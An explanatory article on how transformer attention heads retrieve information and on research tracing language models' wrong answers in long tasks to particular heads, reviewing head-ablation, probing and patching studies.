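# Tracing a language model's wrong answers to a single attention lookup

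## What an attention lookup is and how one could cause a wrong answer

A large language model answers a question by writing one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a few digits. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what the parts of a neural network compute, have proposed that for some wrong answers, most of the computation was sound and one step failed. In that step, the network typically retrieved the wrong item from earlier in the text. This explanation is much more specific than the usual ones, which are that the model reasons poorly or that the problem was too hard for it.

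Whether that is true of a given error is an empirical question, and an awkward one. Even stating it takes some machinery.

### How a transformer writes one token

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of similar layers, usually a few dozen. The model turns each token of the text into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes it through the stack. Each layer adds another vector to it and passes on the sum. This running sum is called the residual stream, and each position in the text has its own.

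Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head compares the current position with earlier ones and copies information from those that match. An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) processes each position on its own and never reads another. So whatever the last position holds about an earlier sentence has reached it through attention. Heads are numerous: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, has 784. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, who study errors in that model among others, write the work of one layer as a plain sum, leaving out a rescaling step for simplicity:

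new residual stream = old residual stream + outputs of all heads + output of the MLP layer

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by a large output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called its logit. The model converts these scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs through the layers again. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass. Much of the later argument concerns the logit margin, which is one candidate token's logit minus its rival's. Since each layer only adds to the vector, the margin between "blue" and "green" is roughly a sum of contributions from heads and MLP layers, some of which raise it and others lower it.

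### Matching and copying

A language model might be given the text "Alice keeps the red key, Bob keeps the blue key, Carla keeps the green key. The colour of Bob's key is". To continue with "blue", the model has to find where the text mentions Bob's key and bring the colour to the end of the text. A lookup is one such retrieval by attention, and an attention head performs it in two parts.

The matching part decides where to read. From the residual stream at the current position the head computes a query, q, and from each earlier position j it computes a key, kⱼ. The score of position j is the dot product of the two, divided by the square root of their length d:

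sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which are all positive and add up to 1:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

The copying part determines what information the head adds to the current position. The head computes another vector, called a value, from the residual stream at each earlier position. It averages the values using the attention weights, multiplies the average by its own output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

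A lookup can fail at matching or at copying. Matching fails if the query describes Carla instead of Bob, or if the keys for Bob and Carla are so similar that both receive attention weight. Copying fails when the weight is on Bob's key but the lookup returns the wrong result. Earlier layers may have stored "green" at that position or not yet stored a colour there, or the head's output matrix may write "blue" too weakly to outweigh other components that favour "green".

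Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, separated where a lookup points from what it retrieves in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They borrow their terms from programming: the query carries a pointer, the key carries an address, and a payload is stored with the address. In their stories, two characters fill two containers with drinks, and the model has to name a drink. The researchers ran the model on a story whose answer was coffee, but replaced its internal state at the final position with the state from a second story, which had the characters in the opposite order, different drinks, and the answer tea. When they did this at layers after 56, the model answered tea, because the pasted state already contained the payload. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered beer, the other drink in the first story, because the pasted state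 contained the pointer but not yet the payload.

Beer is the drink in the first story at the place the second story's pointer referred to, and it is the right answer to neither story. So at those middle layers the final position held a reference to where the answer was, and the model copied the answer afterwards. Prakash and colleagues used 80 stories that the model answers correctly, so the experiment shows that the reference and the copying are separable, but not how often either one fails.

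### How more text can spoil a correct match

Matching can also fail because the text contains too many similar items, even when there is no fault in the query or the keys. Suppose a head gives the right item a score of 4 and gives each distractor, meaning each other item of the same sort, a score of 3. With two distractors, the right item receives e⁴ / (e⁴ + 2e³) of the attention, about 58%. With twenty, it receives e⁴ / (e⁴ + 20e³), about 12%, even though its score is still 1 higher than each distractor's.

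Whether the model then writes a wrong token depends on what makes up the other 88%. Over twenty distractors it comes to 4.4% each, and if they hold twenty different colours, the right colour remains the largest single ingredient in what the head copies. But if three of them hold green, green collects 13% and overtakes. (Three times e³ is more than e⁴, so three agreeing distractors beat the right item however long the text is.)

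A wider gap between the scores would protect the lookup. The right item would keep its 58% against twenty distractors if it led by 3.3 instead of 1, and with a lead of 10, the twenty together would take less than 0.1%. The example therefore describes a weakness of heads that separate similar items poorly. The formula doesn't determine how many heads in a real model have this weakness, or whether other heads do the same lookup in parallel and outweigh the bad one.

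### The case for a narrow cause

A model builds its answer token by token, so a wrong answer has a first wrong token. The model wrote that token in one forward pass, and whatever went wrong went wrong in that pass or in the states that it read from earlier positions. Li and colleagues put this as a factorisation. The probability of a fully correct chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer, is the probability of the first step given the question, times the probability of the second step given the question and the first, and so on to the end. A failure of the whole is then a failure of some particular factor, and they take the first wrong token as the place to start looking inside the network. (It led them to certain heads behind wrong names in long chains of thought.)

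This is easy to see in the *Tower of Hanoi* puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. *BeyondBench* (2025) prints an attempt by Qwen3-4B, another small open model, at the seven-disk version, which takes 127 moves. It marks the attempt as correct through move 22. At move 23 the model puts disk 5 on a peg that already holds disk 3. It then writes forty more steps of invalid moves and announces that all the disks have arrived. A grader who looks only at the end sees a total failure, but the first 22 moves are good, and the model wrote the first bad one in a handful of forward passes.

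The first wrong token can be hard to identify. A legal move can lead away from the solution, so the first mistake may come before the first illegal move. In essays and advice, there may be no fact about which token was the first wrong one. Models also sometimes correct an error, in which case the first wrong token did not make the final answer wrong. The argument works best on tasks where a program can check each step.

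If a model makes an error on 1% of steps, at random, and never recovers from one, it solves about 60% of 50-step problems (0.99⁵⁰), 13% of 200-step problems and less than 1% of 500-step problems. Its accuracy per step is the same in all three cases, so a sharp drop in accuracy on longer problems doesn't necessarily mean the model reasons worse on them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same relationship to calculate how many steps a model can take before its chance of failure reaches 50%. For a step accuracy of p, the number is about ln(0.5)/ln(p), which gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%.

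Sinha and colleagues state, and then show, that both assumptions are false in detail. Their task requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In the simplest version, each turn names one word, and the model must add that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models were near perfect on the first turn. Yet without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, got fewer than half of its runs right by turn 15. A constant accuracy of 95.5% per turn would bring the share of correct runs down to about half by then, but accuracy per turn in fact fell as the runs went on. The team planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns and showed that errors in the history make further errors more likely. Qwen3 models that reason in writing before each answer did not show this effect, and GPT-5, with such reasoning,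 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

Sinha and colleagues also tested each part of the task separately. Models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to return the number for a given word, or only had to add two numbers. Keeping a running total caused the trouble. A lookup could still be at fault, because the model also has to fetch the running total from its latest answer rather than from one of the older answers that look just like it, and there is one more of those each turn. The model's answers alone don't show whether it fetched the wrong number or added incorrectly.

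*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) also supports the idea of scattered slips. The researchers split a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi into more than a million separate calls of one move each, sampled every move repeatedly until one candidate led by a set number of votes, and reached the end without a mistake. By their formula, in the worst case of a single rival move, a lead of four votes reduces a 1% error rate to roughly one error in a hundred million. Voting can only help if the right move is the most common one, so if the models had been unable to work out some kinds of move, a vote would have confirmed the same wrong move each time.

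The arithmetic is the same, though, whether a 1% error rate comes from a lookup, an MLP layer or the random sampling of tokens. Meyerson and colleagues gave each call a short, fresh prompt. This removed old moves that might act as distractors, but it removed much else too, so their results don't isolate the effect of distractors. These results make it plausible that most steps in a failed answer were sound, but they don't identify which component failed in the bad step.

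### The case for weak reasoning

The rival account is that the steps look sound but did not come from a sound procedure. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) set out an early and careful version of this account in *Faith and Fate*. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, now several generations old, on multiplication, logic grid puzzles and a dynamic programming problem. They drew each problem as a graph whose nodes are intermediate results. Their first hypothesis was that the models match pieces of this graph to pieces seen in training and string them together, without learning the rule that connects them.

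Several results fit this view. After training on about 1.8 million multiplication pairs, GPT-3 was almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones, and showing it the worked steps did not change that. The computations behind correct answers had appeared in the training data far more often than those behind wrong answers. The strongest evidence comes from products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size left out of training. There, 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one error in the steps, which makes it hard to describe the model as sound except for one slip.

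The same paper also contains the other account. Dziri and colleagues sort errors into local ones (right inputs, wrong operation), propagated ones (right operation, wrong inputs) and restorations (right value, wrong operation). Propagated errors usually outnumbered local ones, as they would if a model made one early slip and then worked correctly. They also prove that if each application of a step fails with probability ε, and a failed chain gets back on track with probability at most c, then the chance of a correct result falls exponentially towards a limit of at most c/(c + ε). With ε at 1% and c at 0.1%, that limit is 9%. This extends the 50-step calculation to allow for chance recoveries, and it holds for any cause of the slips. The team had no access to the models' activations and could not see which tokens a model attended to, so the pattern-matching hypothesis remained an inference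 from outputs.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) extended the argument to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini four puzzles of adjustable size and checked the moves with simulators. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Even with the solution algorithm in the prompt, they failed at about the same size.

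Critics replied quickly, and some of their objections were damaging. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that one puzzle, River Crossing, has no solution for six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, so the original test had penalized models for not solving impossible puzzles. Lawsen also argued that models shorten long answers by choice, and reported that several could write a correct program for Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, though from too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the unsolvable cases and the largest Hanoi puzzles. Their answer to the argument about length, based on inspecting the moves, seems decisive to me. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first error typically came around move 40, far from any length limit, and truncation would not explain an illegal move. Writing a correct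 program shows that a model can state the procedure, but the model may still fail to carry it out.

[Correction: the sentence above that begins "On length their answer" came out garbled. It should read: "On length their answer is convincing: with eight disks and 255 moves to write, the first error typically came around move 40, far from any limit."]

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even when asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, the model failed consistently from about eight disks. On solvable River Crossing problems, it did well even with 100 pairs and a boat that held four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, so length alone doesn't predict difficulty well.

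The sharp drop in accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi is weaker evidence than it looks, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. With a constant 1% chance of error per move, the success rate would be 53% with six disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and under 1% with nine, which looks like a sudden loss of ability on a graph. But a constant error rate doesn't fit all of Shojaee and colleagues' data. If half of all eight-disk attempts fail by move 40, the error rate is about 1.7% per move. At that rate, only 59% of five-disk attempts, which take 31 moves, should succeed, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was near perfect on those. Something about the larger puzzle makes each move less reliable. One account would explain this by more similar items competing in each lookup, and the other by the model working outside what its training covered.

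The disagreement has continued into 2026. *LEAD* (2026) attributes failures more to execution than to planning. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) finds early short-sighted choices whose effects grow until the attempt can't recover. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proposes that long step-by-step execution is inherently unstable, whatever the task.

### What would count as a diffuse failure

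A diffuse failure is an error that many small contributions produce together, where correcting any one of them alone does not fix the answer. It is a more precise version of "weak reasoning", which is too vague to test inside a network.

Suppose "green" beats the correct token, "blue", by one logit, so the margin for "blue" is −1. In a narrow failure, one head might contribute −3 while everything else adds up to +2. Correcting that head makes the model write "blue". In a diffuse failure, 200 components might each contribute −0.01 while the rest add up to +1, which also gives a margin of −1. Correcting any one of them only raises the margin to −0.99, so the model still writes "green". Because both failures produce the same output, counting wrong answers can't distinguish them. Real errors may well fall in between, with five or ten heads that matter.

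The two hypotheses are also partly about different things. A model could rely on patterns from its training and still make a particular mistake because of one bad lookup. It could also follow a proper procedure but fail at one step in a way that can't be traced to a single lookup.

### The levels at which an error can sit

"The model got Bob's key wrong because of X" can mean several things, from coarse to fine:

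- A written step: the chain of thought is correct until the line that gives Bob the green key.
- A layer: "blue" leads in the residual stream up to some layer, and "green" leads after it.
- Attention or MLP: within that layer, the heads bring in "green", or the MLP layer does.
- A head: one particular head contributes most of the push towards "green".
- Matching or copying: that head attends to Carla's key, or it attends to Bob's and brings back the wrong colour.
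- A direction: one component of the vector, say the part that encodes "third person mentioned", has the wrong value.

Finding an error at one level of analysis does not establish its cause at another. A wrong line in the chain of thought is compatible with any internal cause. The layer at which "green" becomes the top prediction may only be passing on an error from an earlier layer. A head that attends to Carla may be working correctly on a bad query from an earlier component, which is then at fault. A failure that is spread out at one level may also be compact at another. For example, forty heads may all push towards "green" because they read the same corrupted direction.

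### The tools

Researchers use five main tools to move between these levels.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a fact, such as the colour of Bob's key, from the model's internal state. If it succeeds at a layer, the state at that layer contains information about the fact.

The logit lens treats an intermediate layer as if it were the last, multiplying the residual stream there by the model's output matrix to show which token scores highest. Doing this for each layer in order shows where the score for "green" overtakes the score for "blue".

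Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or an average to see what changes. Li and colleagues call this knocking out. They set the output of one attention head at a time to zero and measure how the probability of a chosen token changes.

Activation patching replaces a model's internal value in one run with the value from another run to test what that value causes. For example, Prakash and colleagues used it to change a model's answer from "coffee" to "beer".

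Steering means adding a chosen direction to the residual stream, or subtracting it, to change what the model writes. If subtracting the direction for "third person mentioned" made the model answer "blue", that would be evidence that the direction influences the answer.

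## Recalling the wrong name in a long chain of thought

Li and colleagues claim that in long chains of thought, errors occur when a few attention heads push the model towards a wrong token, and that removing just one of these heads often restores the right one. Their main example is a puzzle about a coin that starts heads up. The model reads a list of who flips the coin and who doesn't, and has to work out which side is up at the end. It writes one line for each event, with the person's name, the action and the coin's new state. With 50 events, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's most common mistake is writing the wrong name.

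Recalling the wrong name looks like a failed lookup, since the correct name is in the prompt and the model only has to copy it, but this explanation is hard to confirm.

### Tasks that get longer without needing a new skill

The team wanted tasks in which the number of steps could grow while the skill stayed the same. In the coin puzzle they varied the number of events from 10 to 50. In the other six tasks, the models had to:

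- join the last letters of 2 to 10 words
- multiply a three-digit number by a number of two to six digits
- add and subtract 10 to 50 numbers below 100
- trace a short Python function that tracks how deep a user is in a tree of folders, over 10 to 30 commands
- trace another function that counts how many of 5 to 20 students were doing homework at a given time
- count the fruit in 10 to 50 sentences about people acquiring fruit

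They tested four small open models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Phi-3-mini, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the last without its long reasoning mode. The prompts included worked examples in a fixed format, so the answers were regular enough to sort mistakes by where in a line they occurred. This gave five to nine types of error per task.

One or two types of error dominated in each task. For Qwen2.5-7B, wrong names made up 78.6% of the errors in the 50-event coin puzzle and 96.2% in a 30-sentence version of the fruit task. In multiplication, 96.3% of errors came from taking the wrong digit of the second number or shifting a partial product by the wrong number of places. In the three tasks the team plotted by length, the dominant types increased with problem length, while the others stayed roughly level.

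Some of the dominant errors don't look like retrieval errors. In the homework task, for example, one of the two main types is misjudging whether a time falls within a range. Different models can also fail at different points in the same puzzle. Llama3-8B usually handled the coin events correctly and then copied the wrong final state into its conclusion, which accounted for 72.4% of its errors.

Qwen2.5-7B scored 46.2% on the 50-event puzzle. Guessing heads or tails would do as well, so the score is informative only if the team also required correct steps. If they did, wrong names caused about 42% of the runs to fail, which over 50 steps is an error rate of only 1.1% per name.

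A model may miscopy one name in ninety because names repeat in the list. To write the next name, the model has to find its place, and it could do this by finding the event it has just written down and reading on from there. In a ten-event example from Li and colleagues, Ethan flips the coin three times. Matthew comes next after the first flip, Daniel comes next after the second, and the third ends the list. A head that matched only on "Ethan flips" could not distinguish these places, and longer lists contain more repeats. This mechanism is a guess, because the team measured what heads contribute to the answer but did not report which earlier names the heads attend to.

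### Heads that write the answer and heads that tip it

The team took ten cases in which Qwen2.5-7B wrote a wrong name and ten in which it wrote the right one, and examined the forward pass that produced each name. They scored every attention head in two ways. They did not search the MLP layers, so the results can't rule out a cause there.

One score measures how strongly a head writes a given token into the residual stream at the last position. Let h be the residual stream after all the heads in a layer have added their outputs, let a be the output of one of those heads, and let L(h)[t] be the probability that the logit lens gives to token t. Then:

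writing score = (L(h)[t] − L(h − a)[t]) / L(h)[t]

If the logit lens gives a name a probability of 10% with the head's output included and 2% without it, the head scores 0.8. The team divides by L(h)[t] because these probabilities are tiny in most layers and rise sharply near the last layer. Without the division, only heads in the last two or three layers would score high.

A few heads scored around 0.8, most of them in layers 20 to 26 (Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, numbered from 0). In the error cases, both the right and the wrong name rose over these layers from below 10,000th place in the logit lens to the top ten. When the team repeated the measurement with random tokens, no head scored above about 0.06, so the high scores are specific to the token the model was about to write.

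Li and colleagues call these answer-writing heads. Six of the top ten were the same whether the model was about to write a right name or a wrong one. In the error cases, the team applied the logit lens to two of them, head 1 of layer 22 and head 11 of layer 23. The wrong name ranked 2.5 on average and the right name 4.3. The right name had therefore reached these heads and was one of the leading candidates there.

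The other score looks for heads that favour one name earlier on. It comes from ablating a head at every position in the text:

effect of the head = P(t) − P(t with the head removed)

A positive value means that the head supported t, directly or indirectly. Ten heads in layers 0 and 3 supported every answer. Without any one of them, the probability of the original token fell almost to zero, whether that token was right or wrong. The team calls these basic heads. Among the other heads, those that most supported right names in the correct cases barely overlapped with those that most supported wrong names in the error cases. The team calls these two groups correct processing heads and erroneous processing heads.

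The team then measured how each removal changed the probability of the right name in the error cases. Removing any one of four heads (heads 0, 1 and 7 of layer 0, and head 14 of layer 13) raised it by about 0.6 on average. The ten heads whose removal raised the right name's probability most were also the ones that Li and colleagues had identified as supporting the wrong name. Some of this agreement is automatic, because when the wrong name loses probability, other outputs must gain it. But a third name or nonsense could have gained it instead, and removing a basic head made the right name less likely too.

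They checked the result on new cases from the coin and multiplication tasks, with 100 wrong and 300 correct predictions per task. As before, removing one head made the right token more likely where the model had been wrong and left the correct predictions largely intact. They also repeated their search for correct processing heads on the repaired cases, and 14 of the top 15 were the same as in cases the model had got right unaided.

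The proposed circuit has three stages. Basic heads gather information that any answer needs, two sets of processing heads then promote competing names, and a shared set of answer-writing heads outputs whichever name has more support. There is good evidence that the model could have produced the right name at that point, which counts against the idea that it simply can't handle long lists.

### Removing heads while the model writes

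Li and colleagues used the finding to develop a repair method. For Qwen2.5-7B, they chose eight attention heads that together covered the main error types in five of the tasks, and trained a small separate model to predict which of the eight to remove in a given context.

The method intervenes when the model's uncertainty about the next token, measured by entropy, exceeds 0.3. Entropy is −Σ p ln p over all tokens, which is 0 when one token has all the probability and 0.69 when two tokens split it evenly. The method then removes each of the three most promising heads in turn and takes a majority vote on the token. Another version uses an oracle that marks exactly where the errors are, which is impossible in ordinary use.

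The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on longer versions of each task, with 100 problems per task. For comparison, it includes DoLa, an existing method that contrasts the predictions of late and early layers and doesn't target any particular head.

| Task | Unaided | DoLa | Head removal | Head removal with oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 48.3% | 58.1% | 60.4% | 81.2% |
| Multiplication | 43.0% | 38.5% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
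| Last letters | 11.7% | 8.0% | 16.2% | 23.0% |
| Folder depth | 56.8% | 52.3% | 66.6% | 71.3% |
| Addition and subtraction | 39.2% | 40.0% | 46.0% | 62.0% |
| Counting fruit | 52.0% | 52.3% | 56.0% | 76.0% |
| Homework times | 41.1% | 48.7% | 46.0% | 54.5% |
| Average | 41.7% | 42.6% | 48.5% | 61.3% |

(The seven oracle scores actually average 60.9%, slightly below the printed figure.)

Head removal still gained four or five points on each of the last two tasks in the table, although the small selector model did not train on them. The gain also does not come from extra training data alone, because training Qwen2.5-7B itself to write the right tokens at the same error positions raised its average only to 43.9%.

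The threshold probably accounts for much of the gap between the ordinary method and the oracle. The average entropy at Qwen2.5-7B's errors was below 0.3 on all seven tasks, so the method must have missed many of them.

Other models gained less. The average rose from 32.2% to 37.1% for Phi-3 and from 37.5% to 43.9% for Llama3-8B. Even with the oracle, they reached only 41.7% and 49.3%. Qwen3-8B was already at 80.5% and rose to 82.1%. The team also tested DeepSeek-R1-distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model that can revisit its own steps, on three of the tasks. Its average rose from 43.6% to 47.6%, and its answers became 13.6% shorter. On Big-GSM, a set of long word problems, Qwen2.5-7B gained less than two points.

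Llama3-8B scored 0% on multiplication, even after repair with an oracle marking every error. Perhaps each answer contained several errors and a single failed repair spoiled it, or perhaps removing one head doesn't fix this kind of error at all. On long sums, repair raised Phi-3's score only from 1% to 4%, with or without the oracle. These results don't support the idea that such failures have a narrow cause.

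### Whether any disturbance would have worked

Since the models are less certain where they make mistakes, removing heads might work only because the right and wrong names were nearly tied. In that case, almost any disturbance could change the answer, and the heads that Li and colleagues identified would have no special role.

A near tie doesn't explain most of the errors. In the coin puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B's average entropy was 0.097 where it wrote a wrong token and 0.000 where it wrote the right one. Even 0.097 is very low, equivalent to a split of about 98 to 2 between two candidates. The average could combine certain and uncertain cases, but at most one error in seven could have been an even split. An unlucky random draw doesn't explain the confident errors either, because the team's sampling settings for this model excluded tokens outside the most likely 80%.

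However, the low entropy on correct tokens weakens one of the team's checks. When the model assigns almost all its probability to the right name, many kinds of disturbance should leave its answer unchanged. Correct predictions stayed correct after the team removed a head, but this doesn't show that the removal affected only the cause of the errors.

In one of two further comparisons, the team deleted the model's first choice of token and drew again from the rest. This helped only slightly on the coin puzzle and did substantial harm on multiplication and folder depth. But deleting the first choice guarantees a mistake whenever that choice was correct, while a model with one head removed can still write the same token. The comparison shows that removing a head is the safer repair, but it provides little evidence about what caused the errors.

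In the other comparison, they replaced the trained selector with a random choice from the same candidate heads. The selector did better on all three tasks they tried. For Qwen2.5-7B, removing one of the eight candidates at random corrected 42.3% of held-out errors from the five training tasks, against 79.6% with the selector. So, on average, removing any one of more than three of the eight heads would have corrected a given error. (The team had discarded a small number of errors that removing any of the eight could not correct.) In the other three models, the average is about two heads out of nine or ten.

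That fits poorly with the idea that one head retrieved the wrong name. If it had, removing that head should help, while removing its neighbours should not. Several heads could feed the same later lookup, but then the error might arise in that lookup, and the candidate heads would only influence it.

A better control would remove random heads from outside the candidate set, in the same layers, on new errors. The closest test Li and colleagues offer is their scan of all 784 heads. It shows that removals differ greatly in their effect and that some make matters worse, so not just any removal works. But the scan used only ten error cases, and picking the best of many heads on so few cases tends to overstate their effect.

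Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran such a control in *When Context Changes*, on a related error in which a model gives an outdated value instead of the current one. In Pythia-160M, a far smaller model than Qwen2.5-7B, removing heads selected on other examples corrected 38.4% of the errors. Removing random heads from the same layers corrected 8.7%, less than a quarter as many. If Qwen2.5-7B behaves similarly, most of the effect in the coin puzzle is specific to the chosen heads, but we can't infer the proportion from a different model and a different error.

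However, DoLa, which targets no particular head, did about as well as head removal on the coin puzzle, where wrong names are the main error. It raised accuracy to 58.1%, against 60.4% for head removal, and with 100 problems a gap of two points could easily be chance. DoLa made multiplication worse, so it is not a general remedy. But its result on the coin puzzle shows that a gain in accuracy there is not enough to conclude that a method has found the faulty component.

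### Removing a head from the whole text

The heads' early position is a bigger problem for the lookup account. Three of the four most effective heads in the coin puzzle are in layer 0, and all eight candidates for Qwen2.5-7B are in layers 0 to 3. No earlier layer has processed the input to a layer 0 head, so the head's query depends only on the current token and its position. It can't reflect what the model has worked out about which events it has already covered. Such a head is unlikely to perform the search itself, though it could collect something that a later search needs, such as the number of the current step.

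The team also removed each head at every position in the worked examples, the list of events and the lines the model had written so far. Removing a layer 0 head this way changes the input vectors of all 27 later layers, and therefore the queries, keys and values of every head in those layers.

Several faults would give the same result. The head may have fetched the wrong information just as the model was about to write the name. It may have caused the error earlier, when the model read the list, by making two events look so alike that a later head with a correct query matched the wrong one. Or the head may have played no special part in the error, and removing it happened to shift a later head's scores in the right direction.

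Removing the head only at the position where the model is about to write the name would help to separate these. If that restored the right name, the head's contribution at that moment would matter. If only removing the head throughout the list restored it, the error would come from how the model had stored the events. Comparing the attention weights of later heads with and without the removal would show whether any of them shifted from the wrong event to the right one. Li and colleagues report neither test.

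The label "erroneous" describes a head's effect in a particular context, and the same head can be necessary elsewhere. Two of the eight candidates, head 3 of layer 0 and head 11 of layer 3, are also on the list of basic heads. In the coin puzzle, removing either of them ruined right and wrong answers alike. In multiplication, when the model took the wrong digit, the team repaired the error by removing head 11 of layer 3.

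In Phi-3 and Llama3-8B, though, most of the candidate heads are above the earliest layers, as high as layer 21 in Phi-3 and layer 17 in Llama3-8B. Heads at that depth can use information gathered by earlier layers, so one of them could plausibly search for the next name. The team removed these heads at every position too, but Phi-3 also gets names wrong in the coin puzzle, so it would be a better model than Qwen2.5-7B in which to look for a single bad lookup.

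## Reporting the wrong value from earlier in a long prompt

In the coin puzzle, a model has to keep its place in a list and copy a name, so a wrong name can come from a failure at either. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, tested only the copying. Their prompts state a value, add filler and ask for the value back as a single token. The small open models they tested often fail at this. The team argues that in many of these failures, the model's internal state contains the right value but the model doesn't use it.

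### Two prompts and two margins

In the two-key task, the prompt assigns a value to each of two keys, and the model has to give the value of the earlier key. The prompt reads "KEY1 = [apple]", then filler, then "KEY2 = [banana]", then more filler, and ends with "What is KEY1? KEY1 = [". The next token should be "apple".

In the first-value task, the prompt sets a single key to "alpha", then "beta", then "gamma", with filler after each assignment. The model must then report the key's first value.

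Each stretch of filler is k tokens long. With k = 256, the right value is about 512 tokens back in the two-key task and 768 in the first-value task. The values come from a set of about 50 short words, so a random guess would be right 2% of the time. In most experiments, the filler also contains twelve evenly spaced copies of a rival value, added to provoke errors.

A model can fail by writing something that isn't a value at all, such as a punctuation mark, or by writing the wrong value. Karim and colleagues separate these failures with two margins, which they calculate from the logits at the point where the answer should come:

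gate margin = highest logit of any candidate value − highest logit of any other token

value margin = logit of the right value − highest logit of any other candidate value

The model gives no candidate if the gate margin is negative. If the gate margin is positive but the value margin is negative, it gives a wrong candidate, and only this error looks like a lookup that fetched the wrong item.

The table shows the split, with 800 trials per row. The last column is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors with a wrong candidate.

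| Model | Task | k | Accuracy | Errors with no candidate | Errors with a wrong candidate | Wrong candidates, share of all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Two-key | 256 | 10.7% | 35.0% | 65.0% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | First-value | 256 | 4.3% | 18.5% | 81.5% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Two-key | 256 | 27.6% | 40.2% | 59.8% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | First-value | 256 | 6.1% | 7.2% | 92.8% | 87% |
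| Gemma-2-2B | Two-key | 256 | 99.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | First-value | 256 | 80.1% | 1.3% | 98.7% | 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Two-key | 2048 | 38.5% | 1.8% | 98.2% | 60% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | First-value | 2048 | 0.1% | 46.1% | 53.9% | 54% |

Wrong candidates account for most of the errors in every row, but the error rates vary widely. In the two-key task, 100% of Gemma's errors were wrong candidates, though it made only four errors in 800 trials (0.5%).

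The two kinds of failure also overlap. Qwen2.5-3B gave no candidate in about 31% of its two-key trials, and the right value had the highest logit among the candidates in only a small part of these (5% of all two-key trials). So in most "no candidate" trials, the model would have chosen the wrong value anyway.

The split depends heavily on the filler. With a single repeated token as filler and no copies of the rival, Qwen2.5-3B got only 2.6% of two-key trials right at k = 256. But 79% of its errors there had no candidate, and from k = 512 on, almost all errors had none. The contrast in accuracy is sharpest at k = 128, where the model was right 99.9% of the time with the rival in the filler and 3% of the time with the repeated token. So distance alone doesn't determine whether the model fails, and wrong values are the main error only with some kinds of filler.

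In another task, the prompt assigns a value to only one key, and the rival value appears only in the filler. At k = 256, the right value had the highest logit among the candidates in 91% of trials, although the model's accuracy was only 24% because it usually answered with something other than a candidate. So at that distance, copies of the rival alone seldom outrank the right value. The two-key task adds a competing assignment, but it also seems to put the right value twice as far back, so comparing the two tasks can't separate these effects.

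### Present but not used

Karim and colleagues trained a linear probe on half of 800 trials to identify the right value from Qwen2.5-3B's residual stream at the last position. They tested it on the trials in the other half where the model had written a wrong candidate. Chance accuracy is about 2%.

| Task | k | Model's accuracy | Probe at the middle layer | Probe at the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
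| Two-key | 256 | 20.0% | 8.3% | 73.9% |
| Two-key | 512 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 39.0% |
| First-value | 256 | 6.9% | 4.0% | 35.4% |
| First-value | 512 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 12.4% |

The 74% in Karim and colleagues' abstract comes from the easiest of the four settings. In the other three, the probe missed the right value on most errors, and at k = 512 in the first-value task it found the value in only about one in eight. These figures may understate how much information about the right value the model holds. The probe had only 400 trials to learn 50 values, about eight per value, and a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

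When the probe succeeds, the model can't have failed altogether to look up "apple", because only attention could have brought the right value to the last position, either directly or through a position in between. The probe's low accuracy at the middle layer suggests that the value arrives in the second half of the network, though the team tested only three layers, including the input, where the probe was at chance.

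However, a successful probe doesn't show whether the model used the value. The output matrix is applied to the same final vector as the probe and gives "banana" a higher score. Perhaps "apple" is stored in a direction that barely affects the output scores, in which case "not used" is accurate. Or perhaps the model did use the information, which raised the score of "apple", but something else raised "banana" more. In the two-key task, the average value margin was −1.8 at k = 256, which is compatible with many narrow losses, but it was −7.3 at k = 512, which is not narrow.

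To tell these apart, one could blank out the value and see whether the score of "apple" falls. Karim and colleagues define such a comparison, using the line "KEY1 = [REDACTED]", but they don't report its margins in these tasks.

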